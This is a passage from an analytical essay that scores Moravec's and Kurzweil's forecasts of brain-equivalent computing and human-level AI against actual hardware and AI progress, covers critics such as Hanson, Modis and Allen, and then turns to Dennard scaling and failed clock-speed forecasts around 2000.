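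Yudkowsky therefore dates the book's forecast about two decades too early, but Moravec's summaries encouraged the confusion. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled that *Mind Children* had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for $10,000 personal computers in forty years, as if the performance would come with the hardware. His 2004 account, which gives the date as "about 2020 or 2030", also uses $10,000, although the figure in the book is $1,000. The difference is minor because, in the book, the price falls 10,000-fold in about 20 years, so a $10,000 machine would arrive only about five years before a $1,000 one.

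### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's forecasts for supercomputers did well once he had given up on the Apollo-scale project. By 1998, supercomputers ran at a few trillion operations a second and had already passed the threshold he set in the late 1970s, roughly on schedule. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10 trillion operations a second. *Mind Children* had forecast that speed for $10 million by 2010. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner passed 1,000 trillion operations a second, ten times the threshold he set in 1998 and within the decade he had allowed.

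The forecast of a $1,000 machine is harder to score because a computer's speed depends on which kind of operation is counted. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, can do about 100 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision and up to 3,356 trillion at the low precision that suits AI programs. After inflation, $2,000 in 2025 is worth about as much as $1,000 in 1998. The card needs a computer to run in, and few programs reach its top speed. Even so, hardware of roughly the power and price that Moravec described arrived in the 2020s.

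The computing power Moravec forecast came from specialised chips, a route he had doubted. Dan Clemmensen, a reader of Moravec's 1998 paper, suggested that such chips might deliver it sooner than general-purpose processors. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a strong example, but thought the advantage might be fleeting because ordinary processors usually caught up. He had seen robotics groups spend years on special-purpose machines that were obsolete by the time they worked. Graphics chips kept their advantage, however, and most AI now runs on them or on similar chips.

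### When the AI arrived

Moravec's forecast of AI is much harder to score, partly because he gave several dates. In the 1998 paper he compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He expected the water to cover the peaks within half a century, by about 2048. But in his replies to readers he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020".

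Moravec's shorter-term forecasts for robots were too optimistic. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 article for *Scientific American*, he predicted human-sized mobile robots by 2010, and he told his critics that the robots of 2010 would move and perceive about as well as a lizard. No general-purpose robot of that kind was on sale by then. When the Virginia Tech cluster passed 10 trillion operations a second, he rated the computers in self-navigating vehicles from Seegrid, a company he had co-founded, at about the brainpower of a guppy.

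By late 2026 AI models could prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, discuss almost any subject, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Robots were still much worse than people at handling unfamiliar objects and places. Moravec's order of difficulty has therefore held up fairly well, although machines became good at conversation much sooner than at hand-eye coordination. His 2020 date was too early for AI as capable as a person at everything, and 2048 is still to come.

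The hardware may have arrived long before anyone knew how to use it to match the brain. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, converted Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 30 trillion FLOP/s and found that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. She wrote that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution", but no such revolution was under way.

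The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had allowed for such a delay. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used hardware trends to predict that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He expected developing the software to take many false starts and experiments, so he thought the machines would probably come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. He also reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain, and another thought they might be 10 billion times too weak.

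The other reading is that AI came about when Moravec expected because researchers finally had the hardware. AI researchers needed cheap machines to experiment on and could not use the first supercomputer that was fast enough, so Moravec never claimed that AI would appear as soon as that machine existed. Progress was rapid once graphics chips gave researchers the computing power. Shah and colleagues quote Moravec's claim that AI improves "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware", and cite later successes in language and the board game Go as support.

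This second reading is closer to what happened, but the good match in dates is partly luck. It depends on a computer price of $1,000, and Grace saw no reason to wait for the price to fall that far. Over three years of 40-hour weeks, a $1,000 brain costs 16 cents an hour, while the worker it replaces earns hundreds of times more. She thought someone would build the AI once the computer cost $1 million, which makes Moravec's date more than a decade earlier. On that budget, the hardware was ready well before 2015, and the AI came later than forecast.

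AI companies eventually spent billions of dollars on computers, far more than the $1 million Grace had in mind and on the scale of the project Moravec had imagined in 1974 and then given up on. David Villa, another of the 1998 commenters, had asked why nobody would pay $20 million for a machine close to human intelligence when a little more money might take it further. Moravec answered that the real cost would be hundreds of millions and that too few people believed it would pay off. He already had part of the reason it would, having noted in the same paper that a factory could train a program on a computer 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's and then copy the result into any number of robots. The cost of training is spread over all the copies, so comparing one computer with one worker no longer makes sense.

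### Whose computer sets the pace?

Moravec used his claim about hardware to explain why AI made disappointing progress between 1960 and 1990, even though computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) attributed the slow progress to shrinking budgets for machines. AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. Their spending on machines fell as fast as computing got cheaper, so for thirty years they worked at about 1 MIPS, which he considered the power of an insect. After 1990 the machines could hardly get any cheaper, and the power available to each researcher began to double every year. Programs that could read text, recognise speech and drive across the country soon followed.

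Hanson, an economist, asked whose computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's, a government could speed up AI by dismissing nearly all researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the most powerful computer available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that this maximum had also stayed flat, and Hanson thought some groups had used much faster machines before 1990.

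Moravec replied that the faster machines had been of little use. He had spent a sabbatical trying to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, while his desktop workstation gave 20. The other supercomputers mostly went to weapons designers and codebreakers. He agreed that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would have gained each of them about seven years, but he expected the political backlash to cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, concentrating the equipment would still have been worthwhile.

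Moravec then built a small model in which 1,000 researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a 100-MIPS computer that also costs $100,000 a year. The cost of computing halves every year, so their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the sponsor dismisses half the researchers and doubles the computing of the others, they reach that level in year 19. With only ten researchers, each using a $10 million supercomputer, they reach it in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because many depend on luck and so require "enough lottery tickets". Hanson answered that the model left out the main thing, how the rate of discovery depends on the numbers of people and computers. Without some limit on how many people can usefully work at once, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became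 cheap enough.

By the end of the exchange, Moravec was defending a weaker claim than the one in his paper. He wrote that computing was the "pacing factor" under the conditions of 1998, and that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second. He also speculated that Microsoft or another company might greatly increase the computing available to its researchers. Microsoft did much the same from 2019, when it began to finance computers for OpenAI. But AI companies hired many more researchers at the same time, so we can't tell from the AI boom how much progress the extra computing or the extra researchers would have produced alone.

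Hanson also worried about Moravec's choice of examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they expected those fields to need fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which faster hardware would not obviously help to solve. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs enormous amounts of both computing power and knowledge. Language models later learned much of that knowledge from text, without programmers entering it by hand. This supports Moravec, since the learning takes a great deal of computing, but it also needed a vast supply of digital text and a method that could learn from it. Sarma and colleagues report that, in retrospect, algorithms, data and training methods seem to matter independently of hardware.

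Włodzisław Duch, a specialist in computational intelligence, made a related criticism in 1998. Japan's Fifth Generation project had promised computers that could perform huge numbers of logical inferences per second, but it achieved little. Duch thought a machine needed the right structure as well as speed, and that structure mattered more in Go than in chess. He was right that Go needed more than speed. The program that reached superhuman play in 2016 combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, though this structure also relied on large-scale computing.

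### Muehlhauser's objections

A few years before the boom in language models, Muehlhauser (2016) gave several reasons for putting little weight on these forecasts. His own forecast was for AI that could do 95% of occupations at least as well as a typical worker. He gave a 70% chance that it would arrive in 10 to 120 years, and was confident that it would not arrive within ten. No AI had met that standard by 2026, if only because so many jobs involve physical work.

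He objected that nobody knows how much computing the brain does, which is still true. The estimates Grace surveyed in 2015 put the price of brain-equivalent hardware anywhere from $3 an hour to $1 trillion an hour. The high estimates assume that a computer must imitate the brain down to the chemistry of its cells. AI has since learned to do a great deal of intellectual work without such imitation, so those estimates now look irrelevant to most of what forecasters want to predict. This does not confirm Moravec's figure, because AI models do not work like brains and can be better than people at one task and worse at another.

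Muehlhauser also objected that brains work very differently from computers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similarly suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which groups of components share each function. Neural networks fit that description quite well, but they run as software on digital chips. The difference delayed AI while researchers looked for the right software, but it didn't require a new kind of machine.

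His point that good algorithms can make up for weak hardware, and the reverse, has held up better. The computing needed for a task falls as methods improve, so there is no single threshold to wait for. This also weakens any claim that Moravec's number was right, because a program that needed 100 trillion operations a second when researchers first got it working might need far fewer a few years later. It also makes it hard to credit the progress to either hardware or software. Muehlhauser noted that deep learning owed its success to particular algorithms that happened to suit graphics chips.

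Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. His example was the honeybee, because computers had probably matched its brain but nobody could yet build a robot that lived like a bee. Moravec's scale supports the claim about computing power, since it rates a housefly at only 100 MIPS, a speed that personal computers passed in 1997. Nobody has built the robot bee yet. But the example was a misleading guide to when AI would do valuable intellectual work. A robot bee needs a tiny body, a power supply and good control of its movements, and few companies have much reason to build one, whereas companies have spent heavily on programs that write and reason.

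## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, predicted in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Unlike Moravec, who kept revising his forecasts, Kurzweil has kept the same date, repeating it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a stronger version of the claim, that AI in 2029 will "do everything that any human being can do". The 2005 and 2024 books also give 2045 for the singularity, the point at which he expects progress to become so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly.

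Kurzweil bases these dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that technology improves exponentially because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next. No single technology can keep improving exponentially. Each follows an S-curve, starting slowly, then growing rapidly and levelling off as it nears its limits. By then, people have a strong reason to look for a replacement, and the replacement's own S-curve continues the overall trend.

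Kurzweil argues that computing has already changed its underlying technology four times, moving from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

### From 49 machines to a date

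The main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy after inflation. Even on a logarithmic scale, the line curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He fitted this formula to the data:

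calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent is −5, or one calculation in a little over a day. For 2000 it is 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The doubling time shrinks from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in the early 2020s.

To set his threshold, Kurzweil assumes that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections performing 200 calculations per second. That makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. The formula reaches this level in late 2023, and the essay gives 2023 as the year when $1,000 will buy the computing power of one brain. It gives 2049 for the power of ten billion brains at the same price.

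Kurzweil said that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his brain estimate would shift the dates by relatively few years. That is true on his curve, where a tenfold error in the early 2020s shifts the date by only about three years. But this holds because he assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, so his forecast depends much more on the cost trend than Moravec's did. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value, $1,000 would buy the computing power of a brain in about 2028. If it were a steady 2.5 years, the rate Epoch AI measured for graphics chips, the date would be 2057.

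He supports the acceleration with a small model. The computing that a dollar buys is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing in use. With constant spending, these two assumptions produce an ordinary exponential. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more slowly, but the equations do lead to the kind of curve he fitted.)

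Kurzweil assumes in his model that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, the acceleration weakens or disappears. The model also leaves out the number of researchers, although Hanson had already questioned Moravec about how discovery depends on both people and machines.

Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient." He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, eventually with the help of blood-cell-sized robots that would scan the brain from inside. He predicted human-level AI six years after $1,000 would first buy as much computing power as a human brain. He also wrote that $1,000 would buy the computing power of about a thousand brains by 2030, although his own formula gives about 140.

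The 2045 date comes from another calculation, in the 2005 book. Kurzweil estimated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which was also his estimate for all human brains combined. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on computing, it would buy a billion times that amount. He chose 2045 as the year when new machine intelligence would reach that multiple of today's human intelligence, so the date reflects his judgement of how large a change would count as a singularity, rather than any change in the curve itself.

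### Points on the curve

In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that the fate of a particular project is hard to predict, but that he could give the cost of a MIPS in 2010 or of sequencing a base pair of DNA in 2012 and would probably be right. He compared technology to a gas, whose pressure and temperature follow simple laws even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. The comparison overstates how predictable technology is, because a gas contains trillions of molecules, while only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips.

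His forecasts of prices and speeds have mostly been too optimistic, by widely varying amounts. In his 1999 book, he predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops (20 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) by 2009. The world's fastest machine in late 2010, China's Tianhe-1A, ran at about an eighth of that speed. IBM's Sequoia reached 20 petaflops in 2012, three years late, which is a good result for a forecast more than ten years old.

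The forecasts for cheap machines were less accurate. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that about $6,000 at 2019 prices would buy the computing power of a brain in 2019. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, compared this with an Apple iMac Pro that cost more than $10,000 and could do 11 trillion operations per second, and put the shortfall at about 1,000-fold. The iMac is a poor comparison because graphics cards gave far more computing power for the money, but $6,000 worth of them would still have been a few hundred times too slow.

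Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023, which hasn't quite happened either. The RTX 5090, the graphics card that roughly matched Moravec's forecast, is about 200 times too slow at ordinary precision, but only about six times too slow at its lowest precision. The second comparison is arguably fairer, because Kurzweil's projections from 2000 onwards assumed a kind of calculation, suited to neural networks, that would be at least 100 times cheaper than the ordinary kind. The card does low-precision arithmetic about 33 times faster than ordinary arithmetic, which provides much of that saving, though Kurzweil had expected it to come from partly analogue electronics.

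His later forecasts were bolder. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billionfold since he was a student, about 40 years earlier, and would do so again in the next 25 years. That requires a doubling every ten months. At that pace, computing per dollar would grow about 21,000-fold in the first 12 years, while Epoch AI's measured rate for graphics chips gives about 30-fold. Low-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap but not come close to closing it. The cost of sequencing DNA, however, fell much faster between 2006 and 2012 than the yearly halving he had described.

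### How people would use the machines

Kurzweil's books also contain hundreds of predictions about daily life. He wrote in *Accelerating Intelligence* that computers would "disappear" by 2009, and that glasses and contact lenses would project images directly onto the retina to provide full virtual reality. Marcott reports in *Prediction* that Kurzweil repeated the claim about disappearing computers in a 2005 talk, with 2010 as the date. Computers did shrink, but in 2010 people still carried them as phones and looked at the screens. Kurzweil also predicted in the 1999 book that an artificial environment that convincingly reproduced the sense of touch would be widely available by 2019, but nothing like it was.

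Other predictions came true late. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech to be in common use by 2009. The first such smartphone apps appeared that year, and the technology became good enough for everyday conversation in the following decade. One reader of Stuart Armstrong's assessment of Kurzweil, commenting in 2020, thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had improved greatly in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone could have predicted this in 1999 by extrapolating the methods of the time.

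Even an accurate cost curve does not settle most of these questions, such as whether people want to wear a display on their face or whether they prefer to meet in person.

### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, reviewed 147 predictions that his 1999 book made for 2009. He rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted a prediction as essentially correct if he thought it would come true within a couple of years, arguing that the book made its predictions by decade. An earlier tally, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces, covered 108 predictions, of which he rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct.

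Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he scored this as correct by counting music players and cameras as portable computers. He defended his prediction that "computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by pointing to devices that people carried in their pockets.

Armstrong, who had earlier analysed 95 AI predictions with Kaj Sotala, wanted independent scores. He divided the 1999 book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers from the forum Less Wrong and a Reddit group on futurology. Eighteen people volunteered and nine did the work. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order and rated them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Armstrong told them to allow the predictions until 2011 to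 come true, not to penalise trivial ones, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt on vague wording. A second group, on the volunteering site Youtopia, rated nearly all the same statements but could choose which ones to take on.

Armstrong (2013) reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that the first group rated 42% of the statements as true or weakly true, and the Youtopia group only 30%. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. Thirty-four volunteers returned ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement.

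| Predictions for | Scored by | Statements | Ratings | Correct or mostly correct | In between or undecidable | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 531 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 204 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 105 | 3,078 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

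The volunteers for 2019 agreed with one another moderately well. On the five-point scale, the standard deviation of the ratings for a statement averaged 0.97, compared with about 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over all five points and 2 if half the volunteers chose "true" and half "false". They were unanimous on five statements, all rated false and nearly all about virtual reality or artificial touch. They were most divided, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over whether computing was so widespread that a student without a computer was rarely at a disadvantage. Their second-highest rating went to a prediction that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

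These percentages are rough. The statements aren't independent, so one mistake about virtual reality can count against Kurzweil several times. Some statements are much easier than others. Armstrong's list split a sentence about intelligent roads into two predictions. One volunteer rated the bold one false and the other, that local roads would still be conventional, true. But Kurzweil and the volunteers were judging much the same text, and he gave his predictions for 2009 a score twice as high as theirs. Armstrong still considered him an acceptable forecaster, since even 30% is far better than chance for predictions this specific, but a very poor judge of his own record.

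The drop in accuracy from 42% to 24% counts against the 2029 forecast, because if a law makes technology predictable, its predictions should not become so much less accurate between ten and twenty years ahead. Some people have suggested that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but about ten years early. If so, volunteers who rescore the 2019 predictions in 2029 should find that most have come true.

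### Does the curve accelerate?

The Finnish researcher Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, questioned whether the basic trend was as regular as people believed. He compared the available evidence with the many versions of Moore's law that had appeared since 1965, which covered chips, computer performance and even social development. *Does Moore's Law still hold true?*, an article on his study, reports that none of the versions matched the data well. For instance, processor power had doubled about every three years rather than every two, which is roughly a tenfold gain over a decade instead of a 32-fold one.

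Kurzweil had already argued in the 2001 essay that Moore's law is a narrow statement about transistors, and that the right quantity to track is computing speed per dollar, which also reflects improvements in how engineers design whole computers. This is a fair reply about processors, but it moves the argument to a measure that is harder to define, since someone has to decide how to compare a mechanical calculator with a modern chip.

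The economist Nordhaus's careful study, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, broadly supports Kurzweil on the size of the change. Nordhaus estimated that computer performance has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand. But he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil's formula has growth accelerating smoothly. Both accounts fit slow growth before the war and fast growth after it, but they imply different futures. If the doubling time has been shrinking smoothly for a century, it may well keep shrinking, but a single break in the 1940s gives no reason to expect it to shrink again.

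*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* defends Kurzweil. It extends his chart to 2023, finds that the trend continued almost unabated, and concludes that doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future. This argument has some merit, because Epoch AI's measurement covers only graphics chips and so leaves out the gain that buyers made by switching to them from ordinary processors. The law of accelerating returns predicts such switches. Computing per dollar rose about 40,000-fold between Kurzweil's figure for 2000 and the RTX 5090 at ordinary precision, doubling every 1.6 years. That is faster than Epoch AI's rate but slower than the 1.2 years his formula gives for 2000, and the formula predicts even shorter doubling times after that. The slowdown is hard to see on a chart that spans about 20 orders of magnitude, where even a hundredfold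 shortfall takes up only a tenth of the height.

### Growth that levels off

The physicist Theodore Modis raises a more fundamental objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), arguing that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows a logistic curve, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left. Early on, this S-shaped curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. By the time the gap between the two reaches 15%, the process is at about 13% of its ceiling and has only a sevenfold increase left. From this and a few historical cases, including American oil production, Modis concludes that a trend already large enough to transform society can grow at most about 14-fold more.

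Kurzweil accepts that every individual technology levels off. According to Modis, Kurzweil answers that new S-curves will replace the old ones and that the whole series will reach its limit only after the singularity, too late to matter. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which must also flatten.

Kurzweil and Modis agree that a ceiling exists but disagree about how far away it is. The early part of a curve is a poor guide to its ceiling. When Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population in the twentieth century, it levelled off at around 10 billion, but when he used the past 2,000 years, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion. Kurzweil prefers to estimate the ceiling from the physics of computation, which is a better method in principle but doesn't show what engineers can achieve at a reasonable price. In 2001 he wrote that computing would not approach the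 physical limits this century, but in 2010 he wrote that it would reach them late in the century.

Modis's forecasts have done badly so far. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold from its level in 2012, when Intel's largest processors had about 3 billion. Nvidia's Blackwell chip of 2024 has 208 billion, on two pieces of silicon joined together. He also thought internet use had peaked at 72% of Americans, would rise little above 67% in the European Union, and would reach 33% in the rest of the world within ten years. Around nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, and so do well over half of people elsewhere. These mistakes don't refute the general point about limits, but a forecaster who had used S-curves to predict when computing would stop improving would have been very wrong.

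Modis's criticism of the broader law is more convincing. Kurzweil holds that progress of every kind has been speeding up since the origin of life, and his 2005 book supports this with a chart of milestones, from the first cells to the internet, that come closer together over time. Modis, who collected the data for the chart, points out that some of the dates were his own guesses and that people remember recent events better than distant ones, which could produce the whole pattern. He also extrapolated the exponential, which predicted new milestones as important as the internet in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days by 2022.

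### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 article, summarized in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Developers could get the software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more complicated it turns out to be, and each further step takes more work. They called this the complexity brake.

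In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book and was ignoring its arguments. One of these is that the brain's design can only be so complex, because the genome that specifies it compresses to a fairly small computer file. The genome's size limits how much information the design contains, but not how long researchers would take to work it out, and a growing brain also takes in a great deal of information from its surroundings. Kurzweil also denied that software improves slowly. He cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms.

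Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued instead that engineers with good enough scans could copy and simulate a brain that nobody understands, just as people already simulate other systems they do not understand.

Neither side fully predicted what happened. Allen and Greaves were right that the brain's complexity would slow progress in understanding it, and neuroscientists still lack a detailed understanding. No one has simulated a human brain from scans, and the scanning robots that Kurzweil expected by 2030 are not close to existing. Developers took the remaining route and built AI from scratch, and the brain's complexity did not slow them much. They trained neural networks until the networks worked, without understanding in any detail how they work.

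Kurzweil had described this route in 2001, although he considered copying the brain more promising. He wrote that developers could train very large neural networks to understand language, that computers would be able to read on their own by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This describes very well how companies later built language models. However, he did not derive this forecast from the price of computing, and a reader in 2001 could not have known that it would prove so much more accurate than his predictions about nanotubes and scanning robots.

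### Choosing the curves

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* accuses him of choosing only the technologies that fit his law. The 2005 book has many charts of exponential improvement, in areas such as memory and internet hosts, but none of technologies that stalled. Readers of the review gave many examples, including nuclear power, construction, drug discovery and processor clock speed, which Kurzweil had expected to keep rising. Aircraft are perhaps the clearest case. They got faster for decades, but the speed record for a crewed aircraft dated from 1976, and the supersonic airliner Concorde retired without a successor.

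Kurzweil answers that the law covers only information technologies. In 2010 he illustrated this with razors, which have gone from one blade to two to four without anyone expecting an exponential increase in blades. He argued that information technologies can keep getting past their limits because handling a bit of information takes almost no material or energy. That is a good reason to expect computing to improve for longer than aircraft, which have to push a heavy object through the air.

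Kurzweil restricted the law to information technologies only later. In 2001 he had written that it "applies to all of technology". The restriction is also loose, because he says that other fields come under the law once they become information technologies, and he counts medicine and solar power among them. If a field joins when it starts to improve quickly, no field can be a counterexample. One reader of the review noticed that his case for solar power also switched measures. He began with the falling cost of panels but based his forecast on the growth of total generation. In 2011 he predicted that solar would be able to power the world within 16 years. Panels did become very cheap, but solar still supplies a small part of the world's energy.

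The charge of cherry-picking is weaker for the falling price of computing. Forecasters had been following that trend since the 1970s, so Kurzweil did not have to pick it out from many that failed. The charge is more serious for his forecast of a singularity, which requires biology, robotics and brain scanning to accelerate along with computers.

### How 2029 looks from the end of 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2029 looks far more plausible now than when he chose it. In 2010 he complained that his critics expected human-level AI to take centuries, if it ever came. Given what AI models can already do in December 2026, few people who follow the field would be surprised if a machine passed a demanding Turing test by 2029. The stronger claim, that AI will be able to do everything a person can by then, is much more doubtful, mainly because robots still lag far behind. Well-informed forecasters disagree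 by more than a decade about when AI could take over all human work.

By 2025, progress in AI was making Kurzweil's date look reasonable, but the price of hardware was not. Suppose a forecaster that year had kept his threshold and $1,000 budget but used the RTX 5090 and a doubling time of 2.5 years. Given the card's remaining shortfall, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing power in about 2031 if low-precision arithmetic counts and 2044 if it doesn't. Adding Kurzweil's six years for software gives human-level AI between 2037 and 2050, so the forecaster would have moved the date back by at least eight years.

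Like Moravec, Kurzweil set the budget far too low. AI developers spent billions of dollars on computers instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine to match the brain's computing power. Kurzweil was right that prices would keep falling for longer than many engineers expected, and decades of falling prices increased what those billions could buy. But he also assumed that developers would copy the brain, and the methods that produced the progress owe little to brain scans.

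In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor each bet $10,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with Kurzweil betting that one would. They negotiated detailed rules, and the money will go to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil has also made a film in which an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. In that case Kapor would win the bet, but Kurzweil says he would still regard his forecast as essentially correct. An error of four years would be small for a prediction made 30 years in advance.

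## Processor speed and the price of computing since 2000

Kurzweil drew a single curve for computing, but chips can improve by holding more transistors, running faster, using less energy per operation or costing less. In the 1990s these improvements happened together, so it made little difference which one a forecaster extrapolated. In the mid-2000s, clock speed (the number of cycles a processor completes each second) almost stopped rising, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing.

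### Why smaller transistors were faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens to a transistor when engineers shrink it. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. The energy it uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance, a measure of how much charge it holds, multiplied by the square of the voltage. Suppose a manufacturer reduces all its dimensions and its voltage to 0.7 times their old values:

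- The transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7), so twice as many fit on a chip.
- It switches in 0.7 times the time, so the clock can run about 1.4 times as fast.
- Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 times the old value, so each switch takes about a third of the energy (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

A transistor that uses a third of the energy per switch, but switches 1.4 times as often, needs about half the power. Twice as many of these transistors fit in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat per square millimetre than before. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, allowed a new generation of chips to be denser and faster without running hotter.

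Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage. According to Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), engineers had difficulty going below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked badly once it was less than seven atoms thick. If the voltage stays the same while the dimensions shrink, switching a transistor takes 0.7 times as much energy as before, instead of a third. With twice as many transistors, the chip then produces 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre at the old clock speed, and twice as much if the clock speeds up as before. Most accounts date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2005, but Shape of Code puts it at 2007, when manufacturers also changed the material of the insulating layer.

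### Forecasts of 10 gigahertz and more

Around 2000, the chip industry expected clock speeds to keep climbing. Intel's new Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), or 1.5 billion cycles a second. AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* predicted that the design would reach 8 to 10 GHz within five years, partly because the previous design had sped up almost ninefold over its life. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reported that the Intel executive Paul Otellini also expected the design to reach 10 GHz.

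Patrick Gelsinger, another Intel executive, went further in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), predicting that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations a second. He had some reason for optimism. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data to predict a 250 MHz processor for 2000, but the actual chips were several times faster. Clock speeds had risen 50-fold in the 1990s.

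The forecast failed because of power use, a problem Gelsinger described in the same paper. He calculated that if the trends of the previous 30 years continued, chips would soon use far too much power for any practical purpose. He recommended putting several processors on one chip instead of relying on ever-faster clocks, but he kept the high clock speed in his prediction. By the time Intel was about to launch a 3 GHz Pentium 4, he had lowered his forecast for 2010 to 15 GHz, according to IT World Canada.

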